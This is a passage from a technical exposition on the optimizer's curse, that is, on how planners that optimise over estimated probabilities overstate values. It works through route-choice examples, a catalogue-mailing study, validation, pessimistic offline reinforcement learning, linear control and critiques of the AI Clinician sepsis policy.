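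Researchers in other fields encountered the same problem earlier. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) lists "post-decision surprise" in management research and the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

The robot that has to cross the plant shows what this does to a plan. Suppose route A truly fails 3% of the time, as its 1,000 recorded crossings suggest, and there are now ten other routes. Each of them fails 10% of the time and has 20 recorded crossings. One such route has a clean record with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. The probability that at least one of the ten does is

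$$1 - \left(1 - 0.9^{20}\right)^{10} \approx 0.73.$$

A single failure in 20 crossings gives an estimated risk of 5%, which is higher than route A's 3%, so the planner leaves route A only when another route has no recorded failures. This happens in 73% of datasets. The planner then chooses a route with a real risk of 10% and reports a risk of zero. Averaged over all datasets, the reported failure rate is 0.8% and the real one is 8.1%, although all eleven estimates are unbiased.

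With exact probabilities, an extra route could never make the plan worse. With estimated ones, a single alternative to route A misleads the planner in 12% of datasets, ten do so in 73%, and fifty would do so in 99.8%. Longer records make this much rarer. If each of the ten routes had 100 recorded crossings, at least one would beat an estimate of 3% in only about 2% of datasets. The planner tends to choose routes with short records because their averages vary most. Route A's average is based on 1,000 crossings, so chance can make it look only slightly better than it is.

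Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with a prior before comparing them. Suppose the analyst's prior for any route has a mean failure rate of 10% and carries the weight of 20 crossings. A route with 20 clean crossings then has an expected failure rate of $2/40$, or 5%, while route A has $32/1020$, or 3.1%, so the robot stays on route A. The adjustment changes the estimate much more for the route with few crossings than for route A. Any prior with the same mean would give the same decision if it carried the weight of more than about nine crossings.

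The prior can itself come from the data, which is called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The ten routes together will have failed in about 20 of 200 crossings, which is good evidence that a clean record among them is luck. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that its author's article on decision trees, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, used the same kind of analysis. How well the remedy works depends on the prior. If one of the routes really were safe, a strong prior would keep the robot off it until many more crossings had accumulated.

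In an MDP the planner makes a choice like this in every state, and the errors compound. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions. At each it has two actions, and both succeed with probability 0.95. The log contains 20 trials of each action. Whatever the robot does, it completes the journey with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. For a policy fixed in advance, the estimated probability is also 60% on average, since the ten estimates are independent and unbiased. If the planner instead picks the action with the higher estimate at each junction, the chosen estimates average 97.6%, and the estimated probability of completing the journey averages $0.976^{10}$, or 78%. In this example the choice does no harm, because the two actions are equally good, but the reported value is still 18 points too high.

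### The catalogue study

Mannor and colleagues measured both effects using the records of a company that sold women's clothing by mail order. Every two or three weeks, the company decided which customers to send a catalogue, at about 65 cents each. The data cover 1.72 million customers and 133 mailings over six years, with 164 million observations, each recording one customer's transition over one mailing period.

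The state describes a customer by the time since the last purchase, the number of items bought so far and their average price. Each of these has four levels, so there are $4^3 = 64$ states. The two actions are to mail or not to mail, the reward is the profit from any purchase less the mailing cost, and the discount factor in the main experiments is 0.98 per period. Mannor and colleagues treated the model estimated from all the data as the truth, then checked how much models estimated from parts of the data differed from it.

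They began with the policy the company had followed. They divided the data at random into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each, estimated a model from each part and used it to calculate the policy's value, averaged over the 64 states. The true value was \$28.54 and the 250 estimates averaged \$28.65, a difference that was not statistically significant. The scatter was a bigger problem. The estimates had a standard deviation of \$0.97, so a company with only one such sample could easily have been \$1 or \$2 out.

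This fits their theory, in which the bias for a fixed policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data, but the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of that amount. With plenty of data, the standard deviation is therefore much larger than the bias. A longer horizon raises both. With parts of 1.6 million observations, the average bias was 0.42% of the value at a discount factor of 0.98 and 2.38% at 0.996, while the standard deviation rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004), an earlier version of the study, kept each customer's history in one piece and found a standard deviation of 5.1% of the value with 1.48 million transactions and still 2.9% with 16.26 million.

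Mannor and colleagues also derived a formula for the standard deviation that needs only one dataset, so an analyst can attach a confidence interval to the value of a fixed policy. At a discount factor of 0.98, the true value lay within two of these standard deviations in about 95% of cases, as expected. The formula does not apply to a policy chosen using the same data.

Next they estimated a model from a random calibration sample and used a planner to compute the optimal policy for that model and its value. They then estimated a second model from the remaining data and calculated the same policy's value there. With a calibration sample of about 1.6 million observations, 1% of the data, the first value exceeded the second by an average of 6.3% of the best achievable value. For the company's own policy, the bias had been 0.42% with the same amount of data and the same discount factor, so optimising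 made the bias about fifteen times larger.

The best achievable value was \$33.59 per customer, and the planner's forecast was about \$2.10 too high. Switching from the historical policy to the best one would have gained \$5.05 per customer, so the error was about two-fifths of the possible gain.

Planning from a sample also produced a slightly worse policy than the best one. With a fifth of the data as the calibration sample, the planner still overestimated its policy's value by 1.59% on average, and the policy fell short of the best one by 0.87%. Across seven discount factors between 0.5 and 0.996, the average overestimate ranged from 0.4% to 1.8% and the average shortfall from 0.4% to 1.0%.

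These percentages are modest, but the conditions were favourable. The model had only 64 states and two actions, the company had tried both actions widely, and even the 1% sample averaged about 25,000 observations per state. Mannor and colleagues also sampled single transitions at random instead of whole customer histories, which guaranteed that the Markov assumption held. A planner for a robot or a hospital usually has far fewer observations per state and no guarantee that the assumption holds.

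### What a validation sample repairs

Evaluating the policy on a second model, as in that experiment, is also the remedy. An analyst splits the data into a calibration sample and a validation sample, computes the policy from the first and estimates its value from the second. Random errors in the calibration sample influenced which policy was chosen, but errors in the validation sample are independent of that choice, so they don't systematically favour the chosen policy.

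To see which error this removes, write $\pi^*$ for the truly best policy. Lobel and Parr split the loss from using the plug-in policy $\hat{\pi}$ into three parts:

$$V^{*} - V^{\hat{\pi}} = \left(V^{*} - \hat{V}^{\pi^*}\right) + \left(\hat{V}^{\pi^*} - \hat{V}^{\hat{\pi}}\right) + \left(\hat{V}^{\hat{\pi}} - V^{\hat{\pi}}\right).$$

The first bracket is the amount by which the model undervalues the best policy. The second is never positive, because $\hat{\pi}$ has the highest value in the model. The third is the amount by which the model overvalues $\hat{\pi}$, the policy the planner chose. The loss is therefore at most twice the largest error the simulation lemma allows.

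Validation corrects the forecast by replacing $\hat{V}^{\hat{\pi}}$ with a fresh estimate of $V^{\hat{\pi}}$, but it doesn't change the policy or the loss on the left-hand side. Mannor and colleagues offer no solution to this second problem and doubt that a general one exists, because the calibration data do not contain the missing information.

Splitting the data can make the choice worse. Suppose the analyst with the ten extra routes calibrates on half of each record. Each route with a 10% failure rate then has only ten calibration crossings, and the chance that at least one of these routes has a clean record rises from 73% to 99%, so the robot almost always leaves route A. On the ten crossings held back, the chosen route fails 10% of the time on average, so the estimate is unbiased, but with so few crossings the route shows a second clean record in 35% of cases. Mannor and colleagues suggest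 choosing the split by experiment, since more calibration data tend to give a better policy and more validation data a narrower confidence interval.

The validation sample also works only once. If the analyst checks every promising route against the held-back crossings and keeps the best performer, the analyst has used those crossings to select the route, so their average is again too favourable.

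Validation can also fail less obviously, when both samples share an error. Mannor and colleagues warn that this happens if the analyst imposes the wrong functional form on the estimates, because it distorts both halves. Defining states too coarsely has the same effect. For instance, estimates from both halves of the factory-floor log would understate how often the robot slips on the shortcut across wet patches, so validation would not reveal the error.

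Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large such a shared error can be. They simulated assigning refugees to cities with limited places to maximise employment. The simulation closely matched a real programme, but they built it so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method fits a model to past outcomes, then uses that model both to choose assignments and to estimate the improvement. In the simulation, it produced spurious gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real programmes, using similar methods, range from 22% to 75%.

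The simulation does not prove that the real gains were zero. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the teams behind those estimates produced new ones without such a model and established that there were gains. Evaluating policies with a model is common, though. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues found in *Management Science* over the past decade, 53 did so.

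Their theoretical examples show why sample splitting is not enough in such cases. If a model is too simple for the system, or its fitting method pulls estimates towards a default value where data are thin, models fitted to separate samples err in the same direction and the optimiser exploits the shared error. Bastani and colleagues agree that splitting works for plain averages over a short list of options. It is therefore better for an analyst who adjusts estimates with a prior before planning to validate on the raw counts, because a misjudged prior would distort the estimates from both samples in the same way.

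When the data come from randomised decisions with known probabilities, inverse probability weighting can evaluate a new policy without a model. The analyst keeps only the held-out cases in which the recorded action matches the one the new policy would have taken, and weights each by one over the probability of that action. The resulting estimate is unbiased for any policy chosen on other data. However, very few cases remain when the task is long. If a coin toss decided each of 20 actions, only about one run in a million would match the new policy throughout.

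None of these checks produces a better policy. In their 2025 paper, Bastani and colleagues therefore change the optimisation to weigh a policy's expected gain against the chance that a held-out test will confirm it. The policy most likely to be confirmed stays close to the one that generated the data and makes a small, well-supported improvement. Pessimistic planning uses a similar idea and lowers the estimated value of poorly tested actions.

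### Planning less far ahead

Errors grow with the horizon, so a planner can also reduce them by looking less far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates two discount factors that most planners treat as one. The first, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, is part of the goal and defines a policy's true value. The planner uses the second, $\gamma$, to compute the policy, and it may be smaller. A smaller $\gamma$ cannot improve the policy if the model is exact, but it can if the model is an estimate.

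Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which the policy is fitted to noise in the data, as a flexible statistical model can be. They hold the rewards fixed and count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At $\gamma = 0$ there is only one, which takes the largest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). Raising $\gamma$ can add policies to this set but never removes any. If the best available reward is not the same in every state, the set eventually contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A lower $\gamma$, which shortens the planning horizon, leaves fewer candidates and so fewer chances for one to look good by luck.

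They also prove a bound on the loss. If the largest reward is $R_{\max}$, the data contain $n$ samples for each state and action, and $|\Pi_{\gamma}|$ is the number of candidate policies, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{\gamma}|}{\delta}}.$$

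The first term accounts for the loss from short-sighted planning and falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second accounts for the loss from using an estimated model. It rises with $\gamma$ and shrinks as data accumulate, so the best $\gamma$ should increase with the amount of data. However, the formula is too loose to be used for choosing $\gamma$. For ten states, two actions, $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and 20 samples per state-action pair, it never drops much below the largest possible loss.

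Experiments by Jiang and colleagues support this pattern. They generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, set $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ to 0.99, and estimated models from between 5 and 50 recorded ten-step runs. In a typical MDP, the loss first fell and then rose as $\gamma$ increased. The best $\gamma$ was on average well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose with more data. They saw the same pattern in a planner that could only sample from an exact model. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of sampled runs.

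To choose $\gamma$ in practice, they used cross-validation, which repeats the split into calibration and validation data so that each part of the data is used for validation once. This did almost as well as the best fixed $\gamma$ at every sample size they tried. They note that the validation values are slightly biased, because the value is not linear in the estimated probabilities. With a small validation sample, this bias could favour short-sighted policies.

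Their random MDPs may overstate how much a planner can safely shorten its horizon. Every action in them leads to one of five states chosen at random from ten, so the effects of a decision fade quickly and planning far ahead helps little. Planning ahead matters more for a robot whose route ends at a drop 30 steps away. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 100 at the drop is discounted to about 4 at the start, and a small reward along the way can outweigh it. For reach-avoid goals, discounting also means that the value is no longer a probability of success. A planner can still use a shorter horizon to generate candidate policies for such a goal, provided that the analyst evaluates them over the full length of the task.

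## When is optimising on the plain estimates good enough?

The errors described so far shrink as samples accumulate. If a planner can sample every action in every state often enough, the plug-in policy has a guarantee that no other method can substantially improve on. A similar result holds for linear control systems. Logs that cover some actions well and others barely do not meet the sampling condition for the plug-in guarantee.

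### Samples for every state and action

Suppose a simulator returns $N$ independent next states for each state–action pair, and the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. The aim is a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in every state, with high probability over the random samples. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the plug-in policy achieves this, for $\varepsilon$ up to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, with a total number of samples of about

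$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Apart from those factors, no method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer samples on the hardest systems of that size. Statisticians call such a method minimax optimal.

With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10,000 state-action pairs. If $\gamma = 0.99$, then $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ is a million. For $\varepsilon = 1$, which is 1% of the largest possible value, the formula gives a million samples per pair, or 10 billion in total. The constants matter too. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) proves an earlier bound of the same form, with explicit constants, for estimating the best achievable values. At 95% confidence, that bound gives about 10 trillion samples. A simulator making a million draws per second would finish 10 billion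 in under three hours and 10 trillion in about four months. A real robot taking one second per trial would need more than 300 years for 10 billion.

The third power of the horizon comes from how errors add up over time. Let the effective horizon be $\beta = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The planner evaluates an action by averaging the value of the next state over $n$ samples. That value can be as large as $\beta$, so the average may be off by about $\beta/\sqrt{n}$. If errors of this size accumulated over $\beta$ steps, the total would be $\beta^2/\sqrt{n}$, and reducing it to $\varepsilon$ would take $\beta^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples per pair. Azar and colleagues noticed that the errors cannot be that large at every step. The variance of the total discounted reward is at most $\beta^2$ and is the sum of contributions from each step. Over $\beta$ steps, the typical contribution is therefore about $\beta$,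 which gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\beta}$. The accumulated error is then $\beta^{1.5}/\sqrt{n}$, so $\beta^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples per pair are enough. In the example, this cuts the requirement from 100 million samples per pair to one million.

The machine that earns 1 in each period until it stops shows why nobody can reduce the power of the horizon further. If it keeps running with a fixed but unknown probability $p$, its value is $1/(1-\gamma p)$. With $p$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.99, the value is about 50, and a small error in $p$ produces an error about 2,500 times as large in the value. Reducing the value's standard error to 1 takes roughly 62,000 observations. Raising both numbers to 0.995 doubles the horizon and requires about 500,000 observations, or eight times as many.

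The number of samples per pair hardly depends on the number of states. With 100,000 states, the same discount factor and a looser tolerance of 10, the formula gives 10,000 samples per pair. If an action leads to every state with equal probability, at least nine-tenths of the possible next states never appear in its sample. Their estimated probabilities are zero, and the others are at least ten times too high. The policy can still be near-optimal because the planner uses the probabilities only to compute averages over next states, and 10,000 samples give a good average however many states there are.

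The planner still uses the same samples to choose its policy and to evaluate it. Agarwal and colleagues deal with this by studying, for each state, a modified model in which that state has a fixed value. The best values in the modified model do not depend on the samples drawn in that state, so ordinary error bounds for averages apply to them. If the fixed value is chosen suitably, the best values in the modified model match those in the estimated model.

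This also limits the optimizer's curse. If the best value in the estimated model is within $\varepsilon$ of the true best value, and the plug-in policy loses at most $\varepsilon$, then the planner's forecast is at most $2\varepsilon$ too high. Enough data for a good policy is therefore also enough for a reasonable forecast.

Much smaller samples can be useful when the tolerance is loose. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the guarantee to every tolerance up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their method adds tiny random amounts to the rewards before planning, which separates policies that would otherwise be nearly tied. They did not need this adjustment for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They also point out that with fewer than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ samples per pair, no method can be sure of beating a random guess on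 the hardest systems. In the example with 1,000 states, that limit is 100 samples per pair, or a million in total.

Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, removed the need for random adjustments and showed that many systems need fewer samples. Let $H$ be the largest difference that the starting state makes to the total reward over a long run, measured relative to the long-run average. For tolerances up to $H$, the number of samples per pair is then about

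$$\frac{H+1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If a robot loses at most 5 units of reward when recovering from any mishap, this gives 60,000 samples per pair instead of a million. The planner does not need to know $H$ in advance, but the theorem assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, except for states it eventually leaves for good under every policy. A permanent crash usually violates this assumption or makes $H$ very large, so the theorem is least likely to reduce the number of samples needed when failures are irreversible.

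The model also doesn't have to be a table of counts. *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) proves a near-optimal guarantee for models that describe states and actions by a set of known features, provided the features are well conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is close to a combination of the others.

### Linear systems with quadratic costs

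Control engineers have their own name for planning on estimates as if they were exact: certainty equivalence. Its standard test case is the linear quadratic regulator. The state $x_t$ is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, the control $u_t$ is the input the engineer chooses, and $w_t$ is random noise:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t.$$

The controller should minimise the long-run average of $x_t^{\top} Q x_t + u_t^{\top} R u_t$, a quadratic penalty on deviation from zero and on control effort. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ are known, but $A$ and $B$ have to be estimated from experiments.

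Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the extra cost of the certainty-equivalent controller is at most a constant times $e^2$, where $e$ bounds the errors in $A$ and $B$, as long as $e$ is small enough. The errors typically shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the number of samples $N$, so the extra cost shrinks as $1/N$. The bound is quadratic because a small model error shifts the controller only slightly from the best one, and the cost is flat around its minimum, so a slight shift raises the cost very little.

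The condition that $e$ be small enough is important. Consider a system with one number as its state, where a deviation grows by 1% per step if nobody intervenes, so $A = 1.01$. Let $B = 1$ be known and let the cost be $0.001x^2 + u^2$. The best controller cancels about 4.2% of the deviation at each step. An engineer who underestimates $A$ will correct too weakly:

| Estimate of $A$ | Share of the deviation cancelled per step | Extra cost in the real system |
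|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (exact) | 4.2% | 0 |
| 1.005 | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| 1.00 | 3.1% | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 2.3% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | Unlimited |

Doubling the error from 0.005 to 0.01 roughly quadruples the extra cost, as the theorem predicts. At an estimate of 0.95, the controller is stable in the engineer's model, but it cancels less than the 1 percentage point by which the deviation actually grows, so the real system drifts away without limit.

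To avoid this, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, fit a model, estimate how large its errors could be, and choose a controller guaranteed to stabilise every system consistent with those errors. Their bound on the extra cost grows in proportion to $e$ instead of $e^2$, but it holds for larger errors.

In the experiments, the state had three numbers, each growing by 1% per step and weakly linked to its neighbours. Over 100 repetitions of estimation and design, each using data from 60 runs of six steps, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the system only about 80 times. When it failed, nothing in the calculation warned the user, whereas the robust procedure reports that it has no solution if the uncertainty is too large. But when the certainty-equivalent controller did stabilise the system, it often had lower costs than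 the robust ones.

As a compromise, Dean and colleagues also tried minimising the estimated cost while requiring only that the controller be stable for every plausible system. This version performed nearly ten times better than the one that also minimised a bound on the worst-case cost. Mania and colleagues explain that once the errors are small, the stability requirement no longer matters and the procedure effectively returns the certainty-equivalent controller. For linear systems, then, plain optimisation is a good default once a separate check shows that the resulting controller is stable across the range of plausible errors. Dean and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this check.

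### Fixed logs and pessimism

A log cannot be extended on demand, and its coverage (how often it contains the states and actions a policy would use) is usually uneven. The robot's log, for example, has 1,000 crossings of route A and 20 of route B.

Pessimism subtracts a penalty where data are thin. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, build it into value iteration for tasks with a fixed number of steps. At each step, working backwards from the end, the planner gives each action the score

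$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat{V}(s') - b(s,a)$$

and picks the action with the highest score. The penalty $b(s,a)$ has to be at least as large as the error in the rest of the formula, with high probability. For counts, it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of trials.

A standard bound for averages that holds for both routes at once with 95% probability gives a penalty of 4.7 percentage points for route A and 33.1 points for route B. Route A scores $0.97 - 0.047 = 0.923$ and route B scores $1 - 0.331 = 0.669$, so the robot takes route A. It would also reject the ten poorly tested routes in the earlier example, one of which misled the planner in 73% of datasets, because no route with 20 crossings can score above 0.669.

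The guarantee is easiest to see for a single choice. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$, $\hat\mu_i$ its estimate and $b_i$ its penalty, and suppose that every estimate is within its penalty of the truth. If $i$ is the option with the highest score and $*$ is the truly best one, then

$$\mu_* - \mu_i \;\le\; \mu_* - (\hat\mu_i - b_i) \;\le\; \mu_* - (\hat\mu_* - b_*) \;\le\; 2b_*.$$

The first step holds because the score of an option is never above its true value, and the second because option $i$ has the highest score. The limit on the loss therefore depends only on the penalty of the best option, however badly the log covers the others. Jin and colleagues prove the same for whole policies, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would incur. They also show that no method can do much better in a class of models with linear structure.

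If route A is better, this bound limits the robot's loss to 9.4 percentage points, and the actual loss is zero. If route B is better, the bound is 66 points, which is too loose to be much use. The robot would also stay on route A until route B had about 370 clean crossings, although a sharper bound for clean records would reduce this number. A robot that follows the policy never collects those crossings, so somebody has to decide to test route B.

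### Optimistic rules can be optimal too

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, cast doubt on the claim that theory favours pessimism. They study a single choice among options with a fixed number of trials $n_i$ each, and rules that pick the option with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero gives the plain average, and a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic, so it favours options with few trials. Xiao and colleagues prove that all of these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided $\alpha$ is not too far from zero.

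This is because the worst case depends on the least-tested option. After 20 crossings, route B could still be much better or much worse than route A. A pessimistic planner loses if route B is better, an optimistic planner loses if it is worse, and their largest possible losses are similar. If every option has the same number of trials, the adjustment is the same for all of them and the three rules make identical choices. This is one reason plain optimisation does well with a simulator that samples everything equally.

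Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule does nearly as well as possible on every individual problem. Any rule that does well on some problems does far worse than another minimax-optimal rule on others, and the ratio between their losses has no upper limit as data accumulate.

Pessimism works well if the log contains many trials of at least one good option. Optimism works well if there is a good option and the log contains many trials of every worse one, which is a much harder condition to meet. If five of ten options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one trial each, pessimism has a better bound on its loss than optimism in at least 251 of 252 cases. In simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism was the best of the three rules grew rapidly with the number of options. With only two options, optimism and pessimism each did best half the time.

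Xiao and colleagues also compare each rule's loss with the difficulty of estimating the best option's value from the data. By that standard, pessimism is nearly optimal and the other two rules can be arbitrarily bad. The choice of standard is a matter of judgement, but this one suits a log from competent operators, who will have used at least one good option often. It is less suitable for a log from a poor procedure, because pessimism tends to repeat whatever the procedure did most. The theorems cover only single choices, so they do not show how the three rules compare over a long sequence of decisions.

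### What the guarantees assume

All these results assume that the planner knows the relevant states, that each recorded outcome is a fresh draw given the state and action, that the system does not change over time, and that the goal is to optimise expected value. Safety-critical uses often break at least one of these assumptions.

Missing state information is common in medicine, where a record rarely contains everything that determines how a patient will respond. A hidden state is less of a problem if its structure is known. Mania and colleagues prove that when the controller sees only noisy measurements of a linear system, the extra cost still grows with the square of the error.

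Independence fails when trials share a day, a machine or an operator. Jin and colleagues allow the people collecting data to choose actions however they like, even in response to earlier results, but each outcome must still follow the same probabilities given the recorded state and action. This condition doesn't hold for the brake that fails only on humid days if the log omits humidity.

Simulators supply independent samples by construction, so they are the natural setting for the plug-in policy. In formal verification, the simulator may be the system under study, and then the guarantee applies directly. When the simulator models a real robot, the guarantee covers only the simulated one, and even ten billion draws from the simulator would not show that its breakdown probability is wrong. Sampling the real robot would require trying every action in every state, including those that would wreck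 it.

Plain optimisation can be good enough when the model differs only slightly from the real system. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, study the average reward per step when up to a share $\sigma$ of the probability for each state and action may move to other next states. They assume that, in every such model, every policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. Let $H_0$ measure how much the starting state matters in the original model, in the same sense as $H$ above. The best worst-case reward per step is then at most $\sigma H_0$ below the best reward in the original model. If the tolerance is larger than about that amount, a policy computed for the original model is also close to the best worst-case policy. With $\sigma = 0.001$ and $H_0 = 5$, this holds for tolerances above roughly 0.005 per step. Tighter tolerances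 require robust planning, which may need more samples.

Of these assumptions, safety-critical uses most often violate the one about expected value, because a rare disaster barely lowers expected reward when rewards are bounded. In the example with a million samples per pair, suppose that one action destroys the robot with a probability of one in ten million. There is a 90% chance that the sample contains no such event, and the planner then assigns it zero probability. Even if the robot took this action at every step, the loss in expected reward would be about 0.001 at most, far below the tolerance of 1, so the plug-in policy can use the action freely and still satisfy its guarantee. An operator who cares about the destruction itself has to set a separate limit on its probability, and would need about 30 million samples of that one action for a 95% chance of seeing it happen once.

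## What happened when estimated models guided decisions in medicine, aviation and robotics?

Data from hospitals, airliners and robots are rarely the independent, evenly spread samples that those guarantees assume. Three projects still used models to guide decisions. One computed a treatment policy from transitions counted in patient records, another computed collision warnings from a simple model that engineers wrote by hand, and a third trained robot controllers on a model fitted to a few seconds of motion.

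### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Intensive care doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. How much of each to give, and when, is uncertain. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues computed a policy for these two treatments from hospital records and presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

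The researchers used 17,083 admissions to a teaching hospital in Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and described the patient at each step by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, each treated as a state. Two more states represented survival and death at the end of a stay. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels, and each of the 25 combinations of doses was an action.

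Komorowski and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities as sampled averages from 80% of the admissions. They excluded transitions seen fewer than five times to keep the policy close to known practice. Survival earned a reward of 100 and death a penalty of 100, with a discount factor of 0.99. The AI Clinician is the plug-in policy for this model. An average stay had about 14 steps, so the estimates came from roughly 197,000 steps, or about 260 per state and 10 per state-action pair. In the catalogue study, even the 1% sample had 25,000 observations per state.

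Trying the policy on patients would have been dangerous, so the team scored it on past records with weighted importance sampling, a form of inverse probability weighting. If $\pi_e$ is the new policy, $\pi_b$ the doctors' observed behaviour and $R_n$ the outcome of stay $n$, its simplest form is

$$w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}.$$

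If the new policy always chose the same action in a given state, a stay with a single disagreement would get a weight of zero. The team therefore scored a softened version that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. This changes little, because one disagreement still makes a stay's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, other things being equal.

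The team built 500 versions of the model, kept the one with the best lower confidence bound, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals. The policy scored 84.5 there, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Ignoring discounting, a score of 84.5 implies that about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% of this group actually died in hospital.

### Objections to the score

A few months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had shown in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that such scores can depend on very few patients. The group, which included three of the AI Clinician's authors, built a similar sepsis model, also with 750 states, and held back 3,855 patients for testing. On average, only 25 of them had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. These patients had short stays, averaging 3.7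 steps against 13 for all patients. Even a policy that copied the doctors' most common action in every state matched only 167 patients.

The alternative was to trust the policy's value in the estimated model, which was about 70. Gottesman and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, so, with stays of 13 steps, a policy under which nobody died would score only about 51. A value of 70 would require both that nobody died and that stays were about half as long.

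Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the AI Clinician's own results, a policy of never giving either drug outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Only patients who received neither drug matched this policy, and they were the healthiest. Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician's score had a similar advantage. When a very sick patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors, but it barely affected the AI Clinician's score if the AI Clinician would have treated that patient differently.

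In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the score for never treating reflects only the healthiest patients. They denied that this explained their own result, since their policy gives more vasopressors than the doctors did. That rules out one form of the bias, but a policy can recommend many drugs and still have a score that depends on a few short, untypical stays. Their objection to Jeter and colleagues' own experiment was stronger. That experiment used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so its failures are weak evidence about the original policy.

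The AI Clinician paper also plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed, but this does not show that the policy was good. Gottesman and colleagues found similar U-shaped curves for their own learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so the patients with large gaps were mainly the sickest, whichever policy was being tested.

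### Inside the sepsis model

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician with its published code and had the simulated stays compared with the medical records. In one state, most of the patients' measurements were close to normal:

| | Doctors' most common action | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids over four hours | 30 ml | 848 ml |
| Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | None | 0.13 |
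| Patients in the training data | 161 | 6 |
| Survivors | 148 (92%) | 6 (100%) |

If the aggressive treatment had the same 92% survival rate, all six patients would still survive 60% of the time. After six survivals and no deaths, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is 39%. Comparing averages ignores this uncertainty, and the rule against transitions seen fewer than five times did not exclude the action. For one patient in this state, who was recovering well from heart surgery, the policy would have restarted large doses of both treatments, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid in the lungs.

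The policy often recommended actions that doctors had rarely taken. In the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, doctors had taken it 6.4 times on average and their usual action 154.5 times. Those states account for 26% of all transitions in the training data. The usual action included no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the policy recommended one in 87 of the 100. The optimizer's curse predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that each recommendation was wrong.

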